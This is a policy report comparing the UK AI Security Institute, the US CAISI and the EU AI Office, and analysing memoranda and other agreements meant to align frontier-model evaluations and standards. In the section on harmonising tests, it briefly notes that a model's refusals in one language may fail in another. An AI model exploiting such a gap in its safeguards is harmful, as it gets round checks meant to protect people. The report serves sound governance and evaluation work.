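# Aligning AI evaluation and safety standards between the UK, the US and the EU through memoranda of understanding

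## The three bodies and what an agreement between them can do

Three public bodies test advanced AI models on behalf of the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European AI Office. They mainly use evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build and offer in all three places. The three bodies can therefore test the same model, but they ask different questions, have different access to it, and have very different powers to act on what they find.

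Many officials and researchers want to align those tests and the standards behind them. Governments have mostly tried to do this through memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written statements of what they intend to do together and are not normally legally binding. What an MOU can do depends a good deal on who signs it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the UK institute began as a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute, whose creation the government announced that November. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair that the new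 name better suited work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

The AI Security Institute's stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its staff track AI development, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, research safeguards, and share findings with allies. This work includes pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

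The institute's place in government may be changing. In July 2026 a minister said it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. On 30 November its website still placed it in DSIT, on the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in its October budget.

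### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 too, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI and stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order kept the existing statutory definition of the technology for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Assessments on the centre's news page still use the abbreviation CAISI.

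NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, on the same site, sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre is industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of US adversaries.

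CAISI is also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which matters to any foreign partner. The U.S. Department of Commerce had given it the same task before the latest renaming. Because the AI Office regulates American technology, this task may set the two bodies at odds over law even where their engineers would agree on how to run a test.

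CAISI is small. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in 2024. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. UK funding has presumably grown a lot since 2024, when Araujo and colleagues recorded £100 million to last until 2030, because spending at that rate would use up the money in under two years. CAISI also has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is filling in.

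### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the EU AI Act came into force (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). The office has kept its name. It is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, which matters for signing agreements.

The EU AI Office does more than test models. The European Commission says it also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and supports national authorities in their own tasks under the Act. Araujo and colleagues left it out of their "first wave" of safety institutes because they treated the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the UK, US and Japanese institutes. They found that its role was otherwise much the same, since it has an AI safety unit and model evaluations are a core activity.

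Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the Office had 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. Araujo and colleagues put its set-up funding at €46.5 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The UK and EU head counts do not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the Office has fewer people to do the testing than the UK institute, even though the Office has the strongest powers of the three bodies and the institute has none.

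### Legal powers side by side

| | UK AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for access to unreleased or closed models | Agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | EU AI Act, for models within its scope |
| Can demand documents | No | No | Yes, Article 91 |
| Can compel access for an evaluation | No | No | Yes, Article 92 |
| Can request corrective measures under a statute | No | No | Yes, Article 93 |
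| Fines | None | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI depends on goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. The weakness showed in autumn 2026, when the institute lost access to new models for 17 days after the White House reportedly asked developers to hold them back. A year earlier, an MP had asked the government whether it would give the institute statutory powers. The written answer, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

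CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and has renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST announced in August 2024 that the US institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety in close collaboration with its UK partners.

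CAISI does only part of the US government's testing of AI models. An executive order of June 2026 created a separate, classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Participating developers then hand those models over for up to 30 days before a first release to selected partners. This assessment is also voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, and the White House was inviting companies to take part when it finished the framework in August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. An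 agreement with CAISI does not by itself give a foreign institute access to the classified tests.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) describes the Act's sequence, in which the Office first requests documents under Article 91, then runs its own evaluations under Article 92, and then moves to corrective measures under Article 93. The Office may evaluate a model only when the documents don't settle whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It may ask for access through the model's programming interface or to its source code, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can impose the fines in the table, which come from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement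 Phase Begins* (2026).

The gap in powers matters less for open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and UK AISI included it in a study of hacking ability, both without needing a power to compel access.

### Three meanings of harmonisation

Harmonisation means making methods or requirements the same or compatible across jurisdictions, so that people in one can use a result from another. People who call for it may mean harmonising evaluation methods, technical standards or legal requirements.

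An evaluation method is a way of running a test. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI, is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%. To harmonise methods, UK AISI would put the same questions to a model in the same way and mark the answers by the same rule. CAISI and Scale would first have to trust a foreign partner with the questions, which Scale keeps private so that models cannot learn them in advance.

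The scoring rule alone can change an evaluation's result. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, reasoning that a model that declines a dangerous request may well be able to carry it out. An institute that counted refusals as failures would rate the same model as less capable from the same transcripts.

Methods have converged somewhat through shared software. UK AISI publishes its testing framework, Inspect, as open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, some of them in the US. Two institutes can still run quite different tests on the same software.

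A technical standard is a published specification, agreed by a recognised body, for how to do or measure something. The UK government wrote a code of practice on the security of AI systems, then worked with the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) to turn it into a standard, EN 304 223, with requirements for developers, deployers and those who look after the data. According to the government's account in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, work is under way at ETSI on a way to assess conformity with the standard. Following such a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. EN 304 223 shows that British officials can still shape a European standard from outside the EU.

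The AI Act imposes legal duties backed by penalties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information, and providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as chemical and biological incidents or loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Neither UK AISI nor CAISI administers comparable requirements.

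Agreement at one of these levels does not bring agreement at the others. UK AISI and the AI Office could run identical chemistry tests, get identical scores, and still disagree about whether the developer has to act on them. Companies can also be subject to the same law but run tests that are hard to compare. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves them to define much of what counts as relevant.

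### Memoranda, treaties and mutual recognition

An MOU records intentions but creates no legal duty, so neither side can take the other to a court or tribunal for ignoring it, and either can stop following it. It needs no ratification, so officials can agree one in weeks. It also does not change domestic law. If a statute forbids an agency to pass on a company's trade secrets, an MOU with a foreign institute does not lift the ban. The title alone does not determine whether a document is binding, since lawyers look at whether the text shows an intention to be bound. Drafters who want to avoid creating a binding agreement therefore write that "participants" "will" do something, rather than using the treaty terms "parties" and "shall".

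A treaty is an agreement under international law that its parties must perform in good faith. Because treaties are binding, approving one takes time and political support. The UK government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A treaty in the US constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In the EU, the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, must approve a treaty, often with the European Parliament's consent.

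In the EU, even a non-binding text may need the Council's approval before the Commission can sign it. In *Council v Commission* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign an addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first. The Commission usually handles non-binding texts through administrative arrangements between its services and a foreign authority. An arrangement between the AI Office and a foreign institute on how to run tests would probably not need the Council's approval, but one that committed the EU to a policy might.

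A mutual recognition agreement is a binding deal under which one jurisdiction accepts tests or certificates from another, as the EU and the US agreed in 1998 for products such as telecommunications equipment. Such an agreement depends on legal requirements to test against. Of the three bodies that would sign, only the EU's oversees such requirements for frontier models.

An MOU is best suited to evaluation methods. UK AISI and CAISI control their own tests, so they can run the same ones, compare results or lend each other staff, as far as their agreements with developers allow. They can argue for the same text in technical standards, but the decision belongs to a standards body with many other members. An MOU can only keep each side informed about legal requirements. The AI Office has more to enforce than the other two bodies but less freedom to bargain, because it cannot waive the Act for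 a partner.

The UK and US governments signed a memorandum between their institutes in April 2024. The AI Office appears to have no memorandum with either institute, but it opened a technical dialogue with the US institute in July 2024. In November 2026, the UK and the EU announced a digital partnership that could extend to AI safety.

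## What the agreements say

Of the three agreements between the UK, the US and the EU, only the UK–US memorandum contains a promise to test a model together. The EU and the US agreed to exchange scientific information. The UK and the EU have so far agreed to launch a partnership that might include AI safety. All three texts are brief on AI safety and use cautious verbs such as "intend", "explore" and "could", so small differences in wording matter.

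### The UK–US memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum on 1 April 2024. The three official documents that describe it are summaries, so a clause missing from all of them may still be in the signed memorandum. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is a note of a few hundred words that, by its own description, "summarises key elements". Donelan gave MPs much the same list two weeks later, in a statement on the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) page. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* covers less. The British government sometimes publishes such memoranda clause by clause, as it did two months before this signing with one on computing power, the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI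 compute* (2024).

The overall aim is an "interoperable" programme of work and approach to safety research. This is less demanding than a joint programme, because the institutes can work separately as long as each can use what the other produces. The two governments also wanted alignment to increase over time, but the note sets no target for it and no way to measure it.

The institutes "intend" to do five things under that aim. One is to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methodologies, infrastructures and processes. The note doesn't define these terms, but they could cover how to phrase questions and mark answers, which software to run the tests on, and how to arrange access with a developer. That breadth is useful because any of these details may be the reason two institutes get different scores for the same model. But the clause doesn't oblige the institutes to use a common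 test.

The institutes also intend to perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model. This is the only item with a number in it, so it is the easiest for an outsider to check. Anyone can put questions to a publicly accessible model, so the institutes could run the exercise without asking a developer for confidential access, which made the commitment easier to keep. But the commitment left out pre-deployment evaluation, when the developer still has time to fix a problem. One exercise was only the minimum, and the institutes' August 2024 plan to work together on feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI already went beyond it.

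Under the research clause, the institutes would advance scientific knowledge of frontier models and "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment" on safety and security. "Sociotechnical" usually refers to the way a technology and the people who use it affect each other. The phrase suggests that joint research might influence both governments' policies, but neither government promises to change a policy because of it.

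The institutes intend to "explore" personnel exchanges, a commitment they could meet by discussing exchanges and deciding against them. The US Department of Commerce wrote in the heading of its announcement that the institutes would use expert personnel exchanges to build shared capabilities, but wrote further down that they were exploring them.

The information clause is the broadest of the five and has the broadest exceptions. The institutes intend to share information about all their work, in accordance with national laws, regulations "and contracts". Those contracts presumably include developers' agreements to give an institute access to their models. If such an agreement requires the institute to keep test transcripts confidential, it takes precedence over the non-binding memorandum, so a company that did not sign the memorandum can limit what the two governments share under it.

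In the last part of the note, the two governments "remain committed" to similar collaborations with other countries and intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing and for the development, deployment and use of frontier models. The memorandum therefore does not rule out similar collaboration with the EU. Donelan was firmer in Parliament, where she said that the institutes "will work together to develop international standards". The note is the better guide to what the governments agreed, since its wording is presumably closer to the memorandum's.

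### The EU–US dialogue

The EU and the US followed a few days later, when the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for EU commissioners and US cabinet members, met in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. In the *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, the AI Office and the US institute committed to establishing a dialogue, mainly to exchange scientific information on topics such as benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), potential risks and future technological trends.

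The ministers expected the dialogue to help with the existing Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management. They called the roadmap essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between their emerging regulatory systems and to cooperate on interoperable and international standards. This comes closer to harmonising law than anything in the UK–US note, although "as appropriate" lets each side decide how much divergence to keep. The two sides also published an updated list of AI terms with joint definitions. The list is modest, but institutes need to agree on what words such as "risk" mean before they can compare results.

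In the same statement, the EU and the US were much more specific about semiconductors than about their AI dialogue, which had no defined mechanism or duration. They already had two administrative arrangements on semiconductors, one to warn each other early about supply disruptions and one to share information about public subsidies, and they intended to extend both for three years.

The dialogue opened in Washington on 11 July 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), the directors of the two bodies led a discussion of best practices and key risks, with three main topics:

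- watermarking and content authentication, which help people tell whether AI produced a picture, recording or text
- government computing infrastructure
- AI for societal good, in particular weather modelling

The participants suited those topics. Academics and civil society representatives joined the session on watermarking, and the US brought experts from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The European side included the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

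The three topics include neither the evaluation of frontier models for dangerous capabilities nor benchmarks, which the ministers had put first in April. The two bodies said they were interested in exploring watermarking tools and hoped to build an international network of institutes. NIST mentions no joint test, staff exchange or date for another meeting. The AI Office was less than six months old, which may explain some of this. Even so, the US institute had by then agreed to test a model jointly with the UK, but had agreed only to further talks with the EU.

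### The UK–EU digital partnership

UK and EU leaders held their second summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), Council document 16174/26, is the official text of what they agreed. The British government published the statement on the Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) page, with explainers on food and plant health rules, emissions trading and a youth scheme, but no separate one on the digital partnership.

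The EU-UK summit joint statement covers the planned partnership in only one of its 72 paragraphs, paragraph 54, according to Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet*. The trade association techUK quotes the wording in *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. The partnership is to enhance cooperation "in areas that could cover" secure connectivity, artificial intelligence ("including AI security and safety"), quantum and other critical technologies, digital wallets and credentials, trust services, online safety and multilateral cooperation. The two sides intend to launch it in early 2027.

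"Could cover" is weaker than "intend" in the UK–US agreement, because negotiators could drop AI safety from the partnership and still have done what the leaders promised. The quoted passage also doesn't mention UK AISI, the AI Office or evaluations. It does put AI safety on the agenda, and it provides for a "common structure" under which officials could later write more precise terms.

The leaders were willing to go further on other subjects than on AI. In paragraph 71, on supply chains, the UK agreed to "ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures" where the two sides cooperate on a particular chain. techUK adds that the supply chains covered include emerging technologies and that the two sides will review progress every four months. Paragraph 54, on AI, contains no similar commitment to align with EU policy and no regular review.

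British politics may keep the partnership vague. Three days after the summit, the Conservative MP David Davis asked whether the partnership could draw Britain into the EU's digital identity system. According to Biometric Update, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that the UK would not join the EU's identity wallet and described the partnership as broader digital cooperation. A promise to follow EU rules on AI would probably meet the same objection, but an agreement to compare test methods should be easier to defend.

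The EU's existing digital partnerships give some idea of what could follow. Canada signed one in 2023, and the partnership's council first met in December 2025. In the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), the two sides stressed interoperability between their regulatory regimes "while working independently", and planned to advance regulatory cooperation on AI and cybersecurity with a view to exploratory talks. Singapore got further, signing a digital partnership with the EU in February 2023 and a separate arrangement on AI safety 21 months later. If the UK moved at the same pace from a launch in early 2027, it would have an AI safety arrangement with the Commission in late 2028. It could well be faster, since UK AISI already exists and the leaders have named the subject.

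### How other agreements differ

The UK and the EU have both signed more detailed texts with other countries. A dash in the table marks a point absent from the official documents and summaries described here. The entries for Germany are based on a trade-press account of the joint statement.

| Agreement | Legal form | Joint testing | Information sharing | Staff exchange | Standards | Deadlines | Published as |
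| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK–US, April 2024 | MOU | At least one exercise, on a publicly accessible model | Across all activities, within laws and contracts | To explore | Work with other governments on international standards | — | Official summary |
| EU–US, April 2024 | Commitment in a ministers' joint statement | — | Scientific exchange on benchmarks, risks and trends | — | Interoperable and international standards | — | Joint statement |
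| UK–EU, November 2026 | Intention in a leaders' joint statement | — | — | — | — | Launch in early 2027 | Joint statement |
| UK–Canada, May 2024, renewed October 2026 | Joint ministerial statement, then a renewed partnership | To explore coordinated evaluations (2026) | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting (2026) | Secondments (2024); to explore exchanges (2026) | Interoperable standards (2026) | — | Joint statement; news story for the renewal |
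| UK–Australia, May 2026 | MOU | Joint research on how to test | Capabilities, risks and testing practice | Possible, in the UK account only | International best practice for testing | — | Official overview and press release |
| UK–Germany, mid-2026 | Joint statement | Collaboration on testing | — | — | International standards | — | Joint statement |
| UK–Singapore, November 2024 | Memorandum of cooperation | Joint development of testing frameworks | Yes, with frameworks to govern it | — | International standards and protocols | — | Press release |
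| EU–Singapore, November 2024 | Administrative arrangement | Yes, on general-purpose models | Expertise and best practice | — | Standardisation for general-purpose AI | — | Press releases |

The EU–Singapore arrangement is the most useful comparison for the AI Office because it shows what the Commission can sign. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists six areas of cooperation, including research, standardisation, tools and benchmarks, and joint testing of general-purpose models. Unlike the UK–US testing clause, the published description does not limit joint tests to publicly accessible models, but it does not commit the two sides to a specific number of tests. The European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024) adds that the two sides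 may extend the list.

Officials signed this text, whereas ministers signed the UK–US memorandum. Roberto Viola, the director-general of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, signed for the EU. He had opened the AI Office's dialogue in Washington four months earlier. The Commission was able to offer joint testing to a foreign institute in 2024, so if it has no similar text with the US or the UK, the reason is probably political will or timing rather than a lack of legal means.

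Canada's agreement changed the most over time. The original was mainly about research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presents it as an announcement of intent. According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), it provided for secondments, shared priority access to a new British computing resource and joint work on "systemic AI safety". The renewal of 13 October 2026 focuses more on security. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the governments plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate security practices. This is the closest any of the British texts comes to mutual recognition, but it concerns security practices and gives no one a right to have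 a test result accepted abroad.

For sensitive reporting, the UK and Canada will use channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They don't need to set up a new system, because those countries already have rules for handling each other's secrets and staff cleared to read them. The same arrangement would suit the UK and the US just as well, but it would not help the AI Office, since no EU country belongs to the alliance.

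Relying on summaries of the memorandum between the UK and Australia is risky because the two governments' summaries differ. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) gives three aims: sharing information, conducting joint research and supporting the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes that work on testing methods. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* states that the agreement will also "open the door to staff exchanges", which the Australian overview leaves out. The two summaries don't show whether the memorandum has a clause on staff exchanges or the British press office was expressing a hope.

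Australia was still setting up its institute when the two governments signed. Germany was at an even earlier stage in mid-2026. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that its National Security Council formally decided on 8 June to found an institute. The AI Security Institute's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* covers research, testing and international standards, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. The statement gives UK AISI a partner inside the EU, but that partner has no say over how the AI Office uses its powers.

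### What the texts leave out

These published texts mostly lack several things that a working joint programme needs. Some of what is missing may be in signed versions of the UK–US, Australian or Singaporean agreements, or in working papers between the institutes, but outsiders can't hold anyone to it there.

The texts set no deadlines except for the planned launch of the UK–EU partnership. This suits the institutes in one respect, because developers decide when to release models and a fixed calendar of joint tests would soon be out of step with those releases. But it also means that the UK and US institutes could have run their one joint exercise within a month or after five years and still kept to the published wording. Leaders can set deadlines when they want to. According to techUK, the UK–EU summit statement gives the two sides six months to agree on tuition fees for each other's students.

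None of the texts names a test suite. Leaving it out of a document that ministers sign is reasonable because models improve quickly, so a test that separates strong models from weak ones this year may be too easy next year, and because some questions have to stay private. But without a named test suite, "a shared approach" has no fixed content. Two institutes could both say in good faith that they share one while using different versions of a test or scoring refusals differently. A short annex could solve most of this by listing the name and version of each test, the scoring rule and the number of attempts allowed. Officials could update the annex without going back to ministers.

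The agreements cover confidentiality in slightly more detail. The UK–US note defers to laws and contracts, and the UK–Canada renewal refers to Five Eyes channels. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) mentions "frameworks around information sharing and intellectual property rights", which the published accounts of the other agreements do not. None of these sets out a procedure for deciding who may see a model's test transcripts, whether the developer has to consent first, whether the receiving institute may pass them to its own intelligence services or regulators, and what happens if a journalist makes a freedom of information request. Without a procedure, officials can decide case by case, which is flexible and may reassure a developer that wants to be asked each time, but an institute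 with an urgent finding may have to consult its lawyers before sharing it.

It is harder to leave open how shared results may later be used in an agreement with the AI Office, because the Office can fine developers. A company might let UK AISI see a weakness in its model on the understanding that the institute only wants to help fix it, but would be much more reluctant if the test transcript could reach an enforcement team in Brussels. A clause barring the Office from using shared results as evidence might persuade companies to agree, but the Office would then have promised not to act on information it held about a dangerous model. The published texts don't address this choice, and any future arrangement between the Office and either institute would have to.

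The agreements also include no procedure for responding to a bad result. If a joint test found that a model could give real help with a biological weapon, the institutes would have no agreed threshold for calling the result serious, no agreed list of people to warn, and no commitment to warn them at the same time. This omission probably made the agreements possible, because a clause requiring every partner to act would ask some to act beyond their legal powers. A duty to notify each other within a set number of days would avoid this problem because it requires no power over developers, although it would still have to respect their contracts.

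The published accounts of the agreements include no requirement for the institutes to report on what they have done. This lets the institutes speak frankly to each other, but it leaves legislators and the public with little information about their work. For example, the UK and Canada announced a secondments initiative in 2024, and in 2026 they said they would explore staff exchanges. Secondments may have taken place and the governments may now want a larger scheme, or the first plan may never have been carried out. A two-page yearly report would have shown which of these happened.

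Review clauses are common in UK–EU relations, which makes their absence here more noticeable. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed most UK–EU trade since Brexit, has one in Article 776. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it required a review in 2026, five years after the treaty entered into force, and the two sides confirmed at the November summit that they had carried it out. An expiry date can also force a review of a non-binding text, because each side has to decide whether the text is still worth having. In 2022 the UK and Singapore renewed a memorandum on digital government services for another three years, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

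The EU–Singapore arrangement sits under a digital partnership whose council meets and publishes statements, which provides a weaker kind of review. In Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting of the European Union*, the two sides reaffirmed their "willingness to implement" the arrangement. That doesn't prove they had done much to implement it, but it kept the arrangement on an agenda that officials had to prepare for. A UK–EU digital partnership could keep AI safety on the agenda in the same way. The UK–US note does not mention a similar body.

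The published accounts contain no exit clause either. Either side can leave without one, but a clause would require notice, set a date for cooperation to stop, and settle how test data is returned or deleted and what happens to seconded staff and unfinished evaluations. One advantage of omitting it is that an agreement with no end date can survive a change of government without anyone having to defend it or sign it again, but such an agreement can also fall out of use without either side announcing that it is over.

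## The case for aligning test methods first, institute to institute

Supporters of these memoranda accept most of those gaps because they mainly want technical staff to start working together. They think the institutes should first use MOUs with each other to align how they test models, and that governments can leave the harder job of aligning law until later.

The governments that signed in April 2024 took up test methods and standards in roughly this order. Donelan told the UK Parliament that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches, which would prepare them to evaluate the next generation of models. She turned to international standards only after that. The US Department of Commerce wanted researchers on both sides of the Atlantic to "coalesce around a common scientific foundation". In its fact sheet for the first meeting of the International Network that November,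 the department also wanted members to avoid duplicating resources and to prevent a "patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

Some researchers expect much more than shared tests to follow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an unusually full sequence, modelled on the international control of nuclear energy. The institutes would begin by running evaluations and building up their network. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, start to monitor compliance, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Belfield also wants countries to regulate at home in the meantime, so "methods first" describes only the international part of his plan.

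Other researchers start from the same facts but put law first. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that a bill the UK government was then preparing needed an international scope, because models and their effects cross borders easily. Two years later, UK AISI still has no statutory powers, so agreements with other institutes remain one of its few international tools.

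### Why harmonise tests at all

The simplest reason is that developers offer the same models in all three markets. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of UK AISI, said in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". A model that can find a serious software flaw in London can find the same flaw in Brussels, so a sound result from one institute is useful to the others.

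This is less true of safeguards. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the International Network agreed that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Estonian. The EU has 24 official languages, so the AI Office would have to do some testing that the other two institutes have little reason to do.

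A second reason is the burden on developers, who may have to give three institutes much the same evidence in three different forms. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that making companies prove a product is safe by "10 different metrics from 10 different jurisdictions" is inefficient and often prohibitively costly, though it gives no cost figures. The money probably matters little to frontier developers, since Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what they spend developing a model.

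Time is likely to be the bigger problem. In the weeks before a release, the engineers finishing a model may also have to arrange access for each institute, explain the safeguards and answer questions about odd results. A company under that pressure can lawfully refuse UK AISI or CAISI, but not an AI Office using its powers, so UK AISI and CAISI have the most to lose from repeated requests. Araujo and colleagues cite press reports that some companies had already failed to cooperate with UK AISI, though the institute denied this.

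Developers may not welcome the remedy, though. Araujo and colleagues point out that a network of institutes can reduce the burden on companies by centralising the exchange of information, but that it also puts sensitive proprietary information at greater risk. A developer could reasonably prefer answering the same question three times to taking that risk.

Incompatible tests also make it hard for governments to compare findings. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on one attempt in ten. An institute that allows one attempt per run will report a success rate of about 10%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). Both institutes have measured correctly, but a minister who sees the two figures could easily conclude that they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

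*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses this kind of problem. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and elicitation (how evaluators get the best performance out of a model). The network wrote it mainly to support third-party evaluators, so it doesn't show that the institutes themselves now test the same way.

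Skilled evaluators are also too scarce for every institute, particularly one as small as CAISI, to build good tests for every risk. CSIS expects economies of scale if institutes divide up research rather than duplicate it. Araujo and colleagues expect diminishing returns as more institutes take up general evaluations, and suggest that each could specialise in its country's strengths.

Some repetition is worthwhile, and Araujo and colleagues say that overlapping institutions can provide extra lines of defence. If UK AISI sets up a test incorrectly, CAISI is more likely to catch the mistake by rerunning the test than by reading the report. Writing several hundred expert questions usually takes far more work than putting them to another model, so it would make sense for institutes to share the questions and still repeat the most important runs.

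The last reason is that one institute may find a risk that the others have missed. In April 2026 UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Her remark shows demand for the findings, but not that other governments would have missed the risk. A warning is more useful when the receiving institute knows the test behind it, because its staff can run the test themselves instead of taking the result on trust.

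### Why use a memorandum

These reasons would support a treaty just as well as an MOU. The case for an MOU over a treaty depends on speed, how immature the science is, differences in law, and trust.

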